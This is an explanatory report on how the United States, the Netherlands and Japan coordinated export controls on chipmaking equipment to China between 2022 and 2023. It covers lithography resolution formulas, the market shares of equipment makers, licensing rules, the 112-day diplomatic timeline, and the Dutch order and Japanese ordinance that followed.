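# How quickly the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinated semiconductor export controls

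## The machines, their makers and how export controls work

Semiconductor export controls are government rules on whether companies may ship chips, or the machines that make them, to buyers abroad. In October 2022 the United States put such controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. American companies do not make every machine a chip factory needs, and most of the leading makers of the rest are in the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries adopted similar controls during 2023. Because AI runs on chips made with these machines, the time the three countries took to coordinate is some evidence of how fast a few states could act together on AI.

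### Why the machines matter for AI

Developers train and run AI models on specialised processors. Companies such as Nvidia design these processors but own no factories. Contract manufacturers, or foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC make them in plants ("fabs") that can each cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. AI also needs far more DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, than conventional computing does, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The Dutch company dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light.

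A country that can neither buy nor build the machines cannot make advanced chips in large quantities. A cut-off takes effect slowly because the country can keep using the machines it already has, although these need spare parts and servicing from the supplier.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites a US government assessment that Huawei, China's largest chip designer, would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy over 14 million AI chips at home that year. The report also cites an analysis that put Huawei's output at 800,000, but even then the US total would be more than 17 times as large. Equipment controls explain only part of this gap, because China's chipmakers were behind before 2022 and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory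 also limits them.

### What the machines do

A fab builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and each layer goes through much the same cycle. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. A coating tool covers the film with photoresist, which reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist through a patterned plate called a mask. After the resist is baked and developed, an etching tool removes the unwanted material with reactive gases, leaving the circuit. Inspection and metrology tools look for defects and measure whether each layer lines up with the one beneath it. The whole process takes up to six months.

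Lithography sets the limit on how small the features can be. The relation that engineers use is the Rayleigh criterion:

$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here CD is the smallest structure the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the optics and the process. To print smaller structures, a maker can shorten the wavelength, increase NA or reduce k₁.

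Dry DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines have air between the lens and the wafer. The most advanced of them use an argon fluoride (ArF) laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre); older types work at 248 or 365 nm. Immersion DUV machines use the same 193 nm laser but keep a thin layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb light of that wavelength, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and with mirrors. With k₁ fixed at 0.35 for the sake of comparison, and typical apertures for each type, the formula gives:

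| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV (ArF) | 193 nm | 0.93 | about 73 nm |
| Immersion DUV (ArF) | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 50 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 14 nm |
| EUV, newest generation | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 9 nm |

These numbers are for a single exposure. A fab can also print one layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning, which produces finer features on an older machine but adds steps and chances for error. Immersion machines can help make "7 nm" class chips this way. (Such "node" names are rough industry labels for a chip's sophistication and no longer measure any particular part of it.) Even on a 3 nm chip, most patterning steps still run on immersion DUV, as Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly* explains.

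The dispute centered on immersion DUV machines because the Dutch government had already stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019. Dry DUV machines are a 1990s technology and matter mostly for older chips.

### Who makes them

| Company | Country | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography of all types; inspection and metrology |
| Nikon | Japan | DUV lithography, including immersion |
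| Canon | Japan | Lithography for older chips |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, etching, deposition, cleaning |
| Applied Materials | United States | Most types, except lithography and coating |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and process control |

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts that year's spending on chipmaking equipment at $136.2 billion. ASML received $27.5 billion of it, about a fifth, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. The House Select Committee on the CCP estimated in 2025 that these five companies hold 80–85% of the market.

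Concentration is much higher within single types of machine. The committee puts ASML's share of lithography at about 83%. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) puts its share of immersion machines at roughly 90%. Nikon, the only other commercial supplier, sold 11 immersion systems in the year to March 2024 and none in the next three quarters. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. It also sold 48 EUV systems that year, according to its *Financial performance*, and no other company makes them. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the market for machines that coat and develop the resist in 2025, according to Envalith, a company-data site and a weaker source.

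The United States makes almost no lithography scanners. Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99% of the world market for them in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. American companies dominate several kinds of deposition, etching and process-control tools. By CSIS's count, 11 types of advanced equipment in the October 2022 rule had no foreign substitute. A fab needs all of these machines, so either group of suppliers could hold up an advanced production line by refusing to sell.

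The American machines might not remain without substitutes. Tokyo Electron already competes with Lam and Applied Materials, and an American exit from the Chinese market would give it and others a reason to develop replacements. Backfilling means selling a buyer what another country's companies are no longer allowed to sell. CSIS, a think tank, estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Nobody has tested these estimates, but they explain why the United States wanted partners.

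Partners had a lot of sales to lose in China. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest equipment makers in 2024, 39% of those companies' revenue. China's own equipment makers supplied only 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 9.6% of what fabs in China bought, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The research firm Bernstein put their share of purchases by fabs in China higher, at 15%.

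### How a government controls an export

Most export controls start from a control list, which defines items by technical thresholds. The list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body of 42 states that agrees such lists by consensus, covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or that can print features of 45 nm or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nm, and by the arithmetic above, the smallest features they can print are about 50 nm. The list therefore covers EUV machines but not immersion DUV machines, and its formula for feature size does not account for multiple patterning.

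A company that wants to ship a listed item abroad must first get an export licence from the government. ASML, for instance, needs one from the Dutch government before it can send an immersion machine to a customer in China.

An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one, depending on the licensing policy. The policy may be to judge each application on its merits or to apply a presumption of denial, which means refusing it unless there is a special reason to approve it. Under the October 2022 rule, applications to supply the most advanced American equipment to a Chinese-owned fab face a presumption of denial, while those for a fab in China whose owner comes from a trusted country get case-by-case review.

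In December 2020 the United States put SMIC, China's largest foundry, on its Entity List of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. SMIC could still buy American machines, because the presumption of denial covered only equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one equipment maker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, approved 110 and denied 22. The rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approved items were very likely not advanced equipment, so the approvals may have been consistent with the policy as written.

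Controls also differ in what triggers them. A list-based control covers an item for every buyer in the country concerned, an end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, and an end-user control, such as the Entity List, names the buyer. In 2022, for example, SMIC made 14 nm chips at some fabs and 28 nm chips at others, and the American end-use rule barred the 14 nm fabs from buying general-purpose tools that the 28 nm fabs could buy. End-use controls cost the exporting country less because they leave the trade in ordinary chips alone, but they depend on knowing what happens inside the buyer's factories. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues for country-wide controls largely because a buyer can move a machine from a permitted fab to a forbidden one.

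Two American rules extend export controls to goods made outside the United States. *De minimis Regulation*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, summarises one of them, the de minimis rule. Under this rule, a foreign product falls under US export rules if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. For most goods bound for China that share is 25%, so a $10 million Dutch machine with $3 million of controlled American parts would need to comply, but one with $2 million would not.

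The foreign direct product rule requires a US licence for certain goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or components, even where the American share of the parts is tiny. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). An etching tool built in Malaysia, for example, can now need a US licence because it contains a chip made with American technology, as nearly every complex machine does. The rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

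### Acting alone, in a small group or by consensus

A unilateral control is an export control that a state adopts alone, as the United States did in October 2022. A state can adopt one quickly because it doesn't need other countries to agree. But if foreign competitors supply the restricted goods instead, the exporting country loses the sales and the target still gets the goods.

Plurilateral control means agreement among a small group of willing states. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, Casey (2023) reserves the term for restricted groups whose members have closely related security and economic interests. Under this usage, "multilateral" describes bodies open to almost any state that meets the criteria. The usage is fairly new and can be confusing, because the Cold War committee in which NATO members and others restricted trade with the Soviet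 bloc had "multilateral" in its name but would now count as plurilateral. In a consensus-based body such as Wassenaar, any member can block a change.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a political understanding on export controls, and each government then used its own legislation to carry it out. No common legal text took effect on a single day, so the process has several dates, some of which differ by country.

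### The six-point clock

Six points mark the way from an American decision to a closed market:

1. First US rule: the United States issues the control that it wants others to match.
2. Political understanding: the governments agree among themselves, perhaps in private, on what each will do.
3. Public announcement: a partner government says openly that it will introduce controls.
4. Publication of the legal text: exporters can read exactly which items the partner's rule covers.
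5. Entry into force: the rule legally binds exporters.
6. End of the last transitional licence: the last permission to complete deliveries after the rule took effect runs out.

How quickly the three countries coordinated depends on which event is treated as the end point. In the first round, diplomacy took 112 days, counted from the first US rule to the political understanding. That understanding did not immediately change what Dutch or Japanese companies could lawfully ship, because neither government had yet changed its rules. An exporter's lawyers would look to the date the new rules entered into force, while a Chinese chipmaker still waiting for a machine would care most about the last transitional licence.

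The interval that matters most depends on the control's purpose. An understanding may be enough to reassure an ally that it will not bear the cost alone. But if the control is meant to keep machines out of a country, any delay before it enters into force gives that country's companies time to stock up. The leaders of the House committee had this in mind in October 2024, when they warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls would lose their effect if they "take a year or more to update".

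The starting point is also open to argument. The first US rule, issued in October 2022, is the better choice because the wider set of controls that the partners later had to match did not exist before then. American officials had consulted allies before that rule came out. By July 2019, according to Reuters reporting cited by CSIS, they had persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for an EUV machine meant for SMIC. Counted from then, the understanding of January 2023 took three and a half years, but the 2019 request concerned one type of machine.

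Some changes have no public date. CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government might never publish a switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. The published dates would then show when companies had to start applying for licences, but not when officials began to refuse them.

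## How the three governments reached an understanding in 112 days

The 112 days run from 7 October 2022, when the United States issued its export control rule, to 27 January 2023, when Dutch and Japanese officials met their American counterparts in Washington. Some of the diplomatic work came earlier, as American officials had been trying to stop Dutch sales of lithography machines to China since 2018.

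### The EUV precedent

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. The Trump administration looked for a way to block the sale. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether its American content exceeded the 25% threshold of the de minimis rule. It did not, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, so the administration had to persuade the Dutch government.

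American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks, some of them at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale during a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019. When Rutte came to the White House on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser raised the matter again, and Rutte received a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

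ASML's export licence for China expired unused on 30 June 2019. The Dutch government had not publicly revoked it, but did not issue another. ASML had applied for a new licence that June and was still waiting in January 2020, while the United States and China both lobbied the Dutch government, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020). The American ambassador confirmed the US pressure that month, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The delay became a halt that was still in place in June 2026, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

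Blocking EUV exports to China was legally easy because the machines were already on the Wassenaar list. ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship them, and the government only had to withhold it. The decision was also fairly inexpensive for ASML, which kept shipping older machines and still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020. Immersion DUV machines were not on the list, so the Dutch government would first have to create a licence requirement to stop their export, and ASML stood to lose substantial business in China.

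### The 2021 recommendation and the talks that followed

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), a group of experts advising the US government, proposed extending export controls beyond EUV machines. Its *Blueprint for Action* asked the State and Commerce departments to align American, Dutch and Japanese policy so that all three countries would apply a presumption of denial to EUV and immersion machines bound for China. The commission expected this to hold back Chinese production of chips at 16 nm and below, and hoped it would also make it harder for Chinese fabs to repair their existing machines.

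The commission foresaw two difficulties. Many allies had no legal power to impose controls on their own and left such decisions to Wassenaar or the European Union. Allied governments might also hesitate to hurt important domestic companies unless those companies gained new markets elsewhere. The commission hoped that American support for new chip factories would provide those markets. It attached a draft executive order under which the United States would coordinate export controls with any key ally able to make the same technology. The Biden administration instead issued the American rule first and secured the allies' agreement afterwards.

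The Dutch trade press covered the proposal within about a week, in van Gerven's article *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*. The Dutch government and ASML therefore had about 19 months' notice of which machines American policymakers might want to add.

Much less is public about the talks between then and October 2022. The United States had been pressing both countries for further limits well before the rule came out, according to *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023). Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the American controls were "not a surprise to our allies", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *U.S. official*. But knowing about the controls did not mean the allies had agreed to match them, and the administration drew criticism in October 2022 for failing to bring the main allies along (Alper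 and Freifeld, 2022).

### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers both chips and the equipment to make them. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, and the chip controls two weeks later. The bureau cited urgency for not seeking public comments first, but accepted them until 12 December, two months after the first controls took effect. On the six-point clock, the American rule had no gap between announcement and entry into force.

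Part of the rule is a new entry on the US control list covering 11 types of advanced deposition tools, which need a licence for any buyer in China. Most lay down metals such as cobalt and tungsten in very small structures. One type can fill an opening narrower than 40 nm, and more than five times as deep as it is wide, without leaving a gap in the metal. The entry contains no lithography machines, which American companies hardly make.

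The rule also has an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence for anything that falls under US export rules, including general-purpose tools, if the exporter knows that it will be used in a fab in China that makes any of these:

- logic chips (processors) at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with a non-planar transistor design
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less (half the distance between repeated features on the chip)
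- NAND flash memory, used for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more

An exporter of chipmaking equipment also needs a licence if it doesn't know whether the fab makes such chips. The rule requires a licence for parts sold to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment, so that they can't assemble the restricted machines from American components. Americans also need a licence to ship or service foreign-made machines for the advanced fabs.

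The rule set a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories and case-by-case review for factories whose owners come from trusted countries. Shortly after it came out, the Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep equipping their advanced factories in China, according to CSIS. Estevez said in February 2023 that a cap on how advanced those factories could become would probably follow.

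The bureau called the controls unilateral and promised to replace them with multilateral ones if an international export control regime adopted controls on the same items. It also justified the rule at length by citing the use of advanced chips in nuclear weapons and missile programmes. CSIS thinks this argument was partly aimed at the Dutch government, because EU law lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods connected with such weapons. On that reading, the Dutch cabinet could act without a vote in parliament or the agreement of other EU countries.

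### Why the United States moved first

CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as quickly as they could, so a long negotiation would have given them more time to stock up. The administration also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself. American equipment makers expected the controls to cost them billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Japan Times (2022).

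The danger was backfilling, in which Dutch and Japanese companies would take over the sales that American companies gave up in China. They had mostly stayed out of the types of equipment that American companies dominate, because catching up would have cost billions in research for a small, unprofitable share of the market. An American exit from China could make that research profitable, and a company that built up such a product line there could then compete with American companies elsewhere.

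Probably little of this could have happened within 112 days, since a new type of deposition tool takes far longer to develop. The immediate problem was equipment that Japanese or Dutch companies already sold. By late November, American companies were complaining that they were losing market share to competitors who could still supply China, according to AJOT's *US tech battle with China is supported by allies and foreign firms*. They lost sales each month without an agreement, which gave the administration its own reason to hurry.

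### From October to January

American officials made very different forecasts of how long an agreement would take. On 27 October, 20 days after the rule, Estevez expected a deal "in the near term", as Nextgov's *US and Allies Developing Deal on Export Controls Targeting China’s Chip Access* (2022) also reported. The deal might cover chips as well as tools, and countries that adopted similar rules could receive exemptions from the American ones.

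A week later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo predicted on television that Japan and the Netherlands would "follow our lead", a remark quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US pressures Japan and Netherlands over China chip curbs* (2022). The same week, she gave American equipment makers a much longer estimate of six to nine months.

At the end of November this longer estimate looked right. AJOT reported that progress had stalled after the United States went ahead alone. American officials, on their way to The Hague for more talks, were confident of an agreement but thought it might take a few more months.

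On 12 December, day 66, Bloomberg reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to join the controls (Carpenter, *Japan and the Netherlands just picked sides in the U.S.-China cold war*, 2022). In January President Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, separately. On Friday 27 January, day 112, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, led talks in Washington with officials from both countries. Bloomberg reported that the talks had ended with a deal (Reuters, *U.S. secures deal with Netherlands, Japan on China chip export limit*, 2023). Two weeks earlier, Reuters had predicted in a headline that the talks would yield "no immediate China curbs".

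Raimondo's estimate implied a date between May and August 2023, so the governments were at least three months early. This comparison slightly overstates their speed because Raimondo was describing an accord that would put limits on Dutch and Japanese companies, and the January understanding did not yet do that.

### What they agreed

The United States wanted two things, according to CSIS. Dutch and Japanese companies should not backfill the equipment that American companies could no longer sell to China, and the two governments should stop exports of advanced lithography machines. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the understanding covered both. No government published the terms, so the evidence for other details varies a lot:

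| Point | Evidence by the end of February 2023 |
|---|---|
| Officials of the three countries held talks on 27 January | US officials, on the record |
| A deal on chipmaking equipment existed | A US official, on the record |
| No backfilling of American equipment | Unnamed sources of CSIS |
| Limits on advanced lithography, including some DUV machines | Unnamed sources of CSIS and Swanson |
| All immersion DUV machines covered, dry DUV machines left out | Inference by CSIS |
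| Components for lithography machines covered | Inference by CSIS |
| Advice and consulting on such machines covered | Speculation by CSIS, which marked it as such |
| Milder treatment of foreign-owned fabs in China | Inference by CSIS |

CSIS inferred where the line probably ran by ruling out the alternatives. The Dutch government had already stopped EUV exports, so an agreement on EUV alone would have added little. The oldest lithography machines, from the 1980s, are no use for advanced chips. China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was already marketing dry DUV machines, though much inferior ones, and controls work less well where the buyer has a domestic substitute. That left immersion DUV machines, which the commission had also singled out in 2021 for restriction alongside EUV. The reasoning is good, but it starts from what the United States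 wanted, and an ally might have agreed to less. *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes press reports from the time that mentioned only "at least some" immersion machines.

There is less evidence of what the Dutch and Japanese governments asked for in return. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that both worried foreign competitors would take over their companies' business in China. An agreement among all three countries partly met this concern because ASML and Nikon are the only commercial suppliers of immersion machines. If both governments restricted sales to China, neither company could take the other's business there. In December the United States had also put SMEE on its Entity List, which made it harder for the Chinese company to obtain foreign components. CSIS thinks this probably helped win over both allies,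 but no official has confirmed it.

The Dutch and Japanese governments insisted on drafting their own measures instead of adopting the American regulations. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, the Japanese rules would not name China. CSIS infers that avoiding a vote in parliament would have suited the Dutch cabinet, because Rutte's coalition had only a thin majority. However, ASML believed at the time that parliament would have to pass new laws.

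### Why nobody published the terms

None of the three governments announced the result. Biden, asked on the day of the talks whether they had covered a semiconductor agreement, said yes but added that "a lot of it is private". The White House spokesman John Kirby would not say whether there was a deal, and Rutte had said a few days earlier that the Dutch government preferred to communicate about the subject "in a very limited way", according to Durbin and Madhani (2023), in *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*. The clearest official statement came on 31 January, when Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said "We can't talk about the deal right now" and suggested asking the Japanese and the Dutch, according to Alper and Shepardson (2023), in *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*.

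The main reason for the silence was fear of Chinese retaliation, according to a person familiar with the matter in a press report that Mayer Brown cites. The Netherlands and Japan both had companies doing business in China, and China's foreign ministry had already warned that month that "the relevant countries" should "do the right thing" and protect the trading system. Without a signing ceremony, the Dutch and Japanese governments could present their later rules as national decisions rather than as part of an American campaign against China.

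Graves called the arrangement a "deal", but some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word because the governments had yet to settle some important details. They still had to decide exactly which technologies to restrict, and there were questions about whether each government had the legal authority to do so. Benson expected that it might take months or years for the three countries' restrictions to match. Calling it an understanding may also have been useful because an informal understanding does not need ratification, though it gives no government a text to hold the others to.

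Because of the secrecy, the companies had to guess what the governments had agreed. On 28 January, ASML (2023) wrote only that "steps have been made towards an agreement between governments", which would still have to become legislation. The next day it said it did not know any details. ASML nonetheless expected no material effect on its 2023 results, given what officials had said, the likely timing of the legislation and the state of the market.

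Because nothing was signed, the date of the understanding is less certain than that of the American rule. The 27 January meeting is on the record, but the claim that the governments concluded their agreement there comes from unnamed sources. Diplomacy took 66 days if the agreement in principle reported on 12 December was already firm, and more than 112 if an understanding requires settled technical terms.

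### The longer clock

The choice of starting point makes a much bigger difference:

| Start | Time to 27 January 2023 |
|---|---|
| American campaign against the EUV sale, 2018 | More than 4 years |
| Rutte's visit to the White House, 18 July 2019 | 1,289 days (about 3½ years) |
| Commission's recommendation, March 2021 | Almost 2 years |
| US rule, 7 October 2022 | 112 days |

The 112 days are a fair measure of how long it took to reach the promise not to backfill. Before October 2022, American companies could still sell most of the equipment in question to China, so there was no gap for Dutch or Japanese companies to fill. The promise also mostly covered sales that these companies had not yet made, which probably made it easier to give.

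The 112-day figure understates how long coordination on lithography took. The commission had named the machines and the three countries in March 2021, and American officials were pressing for tighter limits before the October rule. Through the EUV talks, the Dutch government had also accepted that it might withhold a lithography machine from China for security reasons, and had seen that ASML's other business there could continue. The Dutch and Japanese governments had therefore heard the request before October 2022, but this does not prove that either was close to agreeing on immersion machines by then.

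The EUV case took roughly a year, from the start of the American campaign in 2018 to the Dutch decision in the summer of 2019. It concerned one machine, and the Dutch government already had the power to refuse the licence. The later negotiation covered far more equipment and involved a second ally, yet took about a third of the time. Earlier preparation is one explanation, and the changed political setting is another. CSIS observed that the American response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had increased Dutch and wider European confidence in the United States, while wariness of China was growing.

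It is less clear whether moving first sped up the agreement. The American rule gave the allies something definite to respond to and showed that the United States would accept its own losses. But the talks stalled in the first weeks after the rule was issued, which suggests that the allies did not welcome being presented with a finished rule. There is no public record of the talks before October 2022, so there is no way to tell how soon the three governments would have agreed on a joint rule if the United States had not moved first.

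## How the Netherlands and Japan turned the understanding into law

The controls that followed from the January understanding took effect in Japan on 23 July 2023, 289 days after the American rule, and in the Netherlands on 1 September, 329 days after it. Both governments used existing powers, so neither needed a new statute. This stage still took 177 days in Japan and 217 in the Netherlands, longer than the 112 days of diplomacy before it.

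### The Dutch letter and order

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch minister for foreign trade, Liesje Schreinemacher, told the lower house of parliament in a letter that the cabinet would extend export controls to more chipmaking equipment. The letter, *Wapenexportbeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), names deposition and "the most advanced" immersion DUV lithography. It refers to talks with "international partners" but does not mention China or the United States.

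The cabinet preferred a control agreed through the Wassenaar Arrangement and planned to propose one there. It thought consensus was unlikely because Russia, a member, could block the proposal, so it decided to set up a national control list at the same time. Schreinemacher aimed to publish the list before the summer and promised companies time to adapt.

On 1 December 2022, eight weeks before the understanding, the Dutch cabinet sent parliament a framework for judging exports of chip technology. The framework aimed to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Officials weigh each licence application against these aims, considering the product, the end user and the destination.

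The March letter gave no technical thresholds. ASML had not received a definition of "most advanced" either, according to its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023). It took the phrase to mean its NXT:2000i machine and later immersion models. When the order came out, ASML confirmed that this reading was correct (van Gerven, *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*).

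Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June, and the government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it a week later, on day 266. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), forbids companies to export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence. Exporters apply to Dutch customs and must name the recipient, the end user and the final destination. The government can attach conditions to a licence, or withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. "Export" here means shipment out of the European Union, so ASML needs no licence under the order to deliver a machine to a fab in Germany.

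The list covers lithography machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, EUV pellicles (thin covers that keep particles off the mask) and the machines that make the pellicles. Related software and technology also need a licence. The deposition entries affect ASM, another Dutch equipment maker. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. It estimated that the paperwork would involve a one-off cost of no more than €334,000 for all companies together, excluding any lost sales.

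### The powers behind the Dutch order

The EU has exclusive competence over external trade. *Europe in the New World of Export Controls* (Duchâtel, 2023) reports that critics accused the Netherlands of acting outside the EU framework after news of the January deal. However, the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) leaves member states some room to control goods not on the EU list.

The Dutch order rests on Article 9 of that regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights. Mayer Brown had pointed to Article 9 in February 2023. In March, CSIS expected the government to rely instead on Article 4, which covers items that may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can carry them.

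The order's legal basis is easy to misread because its opening lines cite an "Article 4". This is Article 4 of a Dutch decree on strategic goods, which gives the minister the power that Article 9 of the EU regulation allows. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* later also named Article 9 as the basis.

The order was easier to justify under Article 9 than under Article 4, which would have required the government to connect the machines with weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. Article 9 allows a broader security argument. The order's explanatory note mentions weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, and the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies. The order therefore did not depend on the American argument about nuclear weapons and missiles, which CSIS thought was partly meant for Dutch lawyers.

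Article 9 also let the minister issue the order without a vote in parliament, so the coalition's thin majority did not matter and no new law was needed, contrary to what ASML had expected. The government had to inform the European Commission and the other member states, but did not need their consent. It still spent months explaining the control to them and seeking their support, because Schreinemacher wanted as much European backing as possible. Other member states could also adopt the control themselves.

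### How the order caught immersion machines

The Wassenaar list and the Dutch order use the same formula for the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print, which they call the minimum resolvable feature size (MRF):

$$MRF = \frac{K \times \lambda}{NA}$$

This is the Rayleigh criterion with a fixed value of K. Both texts also set the same limit, 45 nm. The difference is in K. The Wassenaar value is 0.35, which also appears in the older Japanese entry reproduced in CISTEC's *リソグラフィ装置* (2026), a guide from a Japanese association that advises exporters. An immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35 then comes out at

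$$\frac{0.35 \times 193}{1.35} \approx 50.0 \text{ nm}$$

and escapes the control by 5 nm. The Dutch order sets K at 0.25, and the same machine comes out at

$$\frac{0.25 \times 193}{1.35} \approx 35.7 \text{ nm}$$

which is well under the limit. Nothing about the machine has changed. The theoretical minimum of K for a single exposure is 0.25, so the Dutch formula judges a machine by the best result it could ever achieve in one pass.

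| Machine | NA | MRF with K = 0.35 | MRF with K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV, 193 nm | 0.93 | 72.6 nm | 51.9 nm |
| Immersion DUV, 193 nm | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | 35.7 nm |

The new K value of 0.25 puts the control's threshold between dry and immersion machines. At that value, a 193 nm machine needs an aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nm, and a dry machine's aperture cannot exceed 1 in air. At the old value of 0.35, it would need an aperture of 1.50, which is out of reach even with water under the lens, so the old control could not have covered any 193 nm machine that used water.

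The Dutch order has a second test, which exempts some immersion machines. A machine needs a licence only if its "dedicated chuck overlay" is 1.50 nm or less. Overlay is the accuracy with which a machine aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. It matters a lot in multiple patterning, because the separate exposures have to line up.

A machine must meet both tests to fall under the order. In September 2023, for example, an immersion machine with an overlay of 1.4 nm needed a licence, but one with an overlay of 2.0 nm did not. The government closed most of this gap a year later by extending the control to machines with an overlay of up to 2.40 nm.

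The overlay limit let ASML keep selling older immersion models to China. ASML pointed out in March that these work well for customers who mainly make older chips. The limit also explains how the company could expect no material effect on its 2023 results even though the order mainly concerned immersion machines.

### The Japanese ordinance

Japanese export control law has three levels. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 requires licences for exports that could affect international security. A cabinet order under the act lists broad categories of goods, and an ordinance of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) specifies the exact items. The cabinet order already had a category for equipment that makes or tests semiconductors, so METI only needed to amend its ordinance, as Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang (2023) explain in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced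 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The amendment raised the number of equipment types that need a licence from 10 to 33.

METI published a draft on 31 March 2023 (day 175) and accepted public comments until 29 April. It promulgated the final ordinance on 23 May (day 228), which took effect two months later, after what Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023) calls a "public awareness period". Unlike the Dutch letter of 8 March, the Japanese draft contained detailed specifications. Japanese exporters therefore had nearly four months to study them before the rule became binding, while Dutch exporters had nine weeks.

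Baker McKenzie (2023) breaks down the 23 new items by type:

| Type | Items | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Removing oxides, residues and other contaminants from wafers |
| Deposition | 11 | Films of cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium and insulating materials; coatings for EUV masks |
| Annealing | 1 | Heat treatment that removes gaps inside a film |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion machines; resist coaters and developers for EUV; EUV pellicles and the machines that make them |
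| Etching | 3 | Tools for three-dimensional transistors and for very deep, narrow holes |
| Inspection | 1 | Checking EUV masks for defects |

Japan's list is much longer than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make more kinds of equipment. For instance, it covers coaters and developers, which Tokyo Electron sells with almost no competition.

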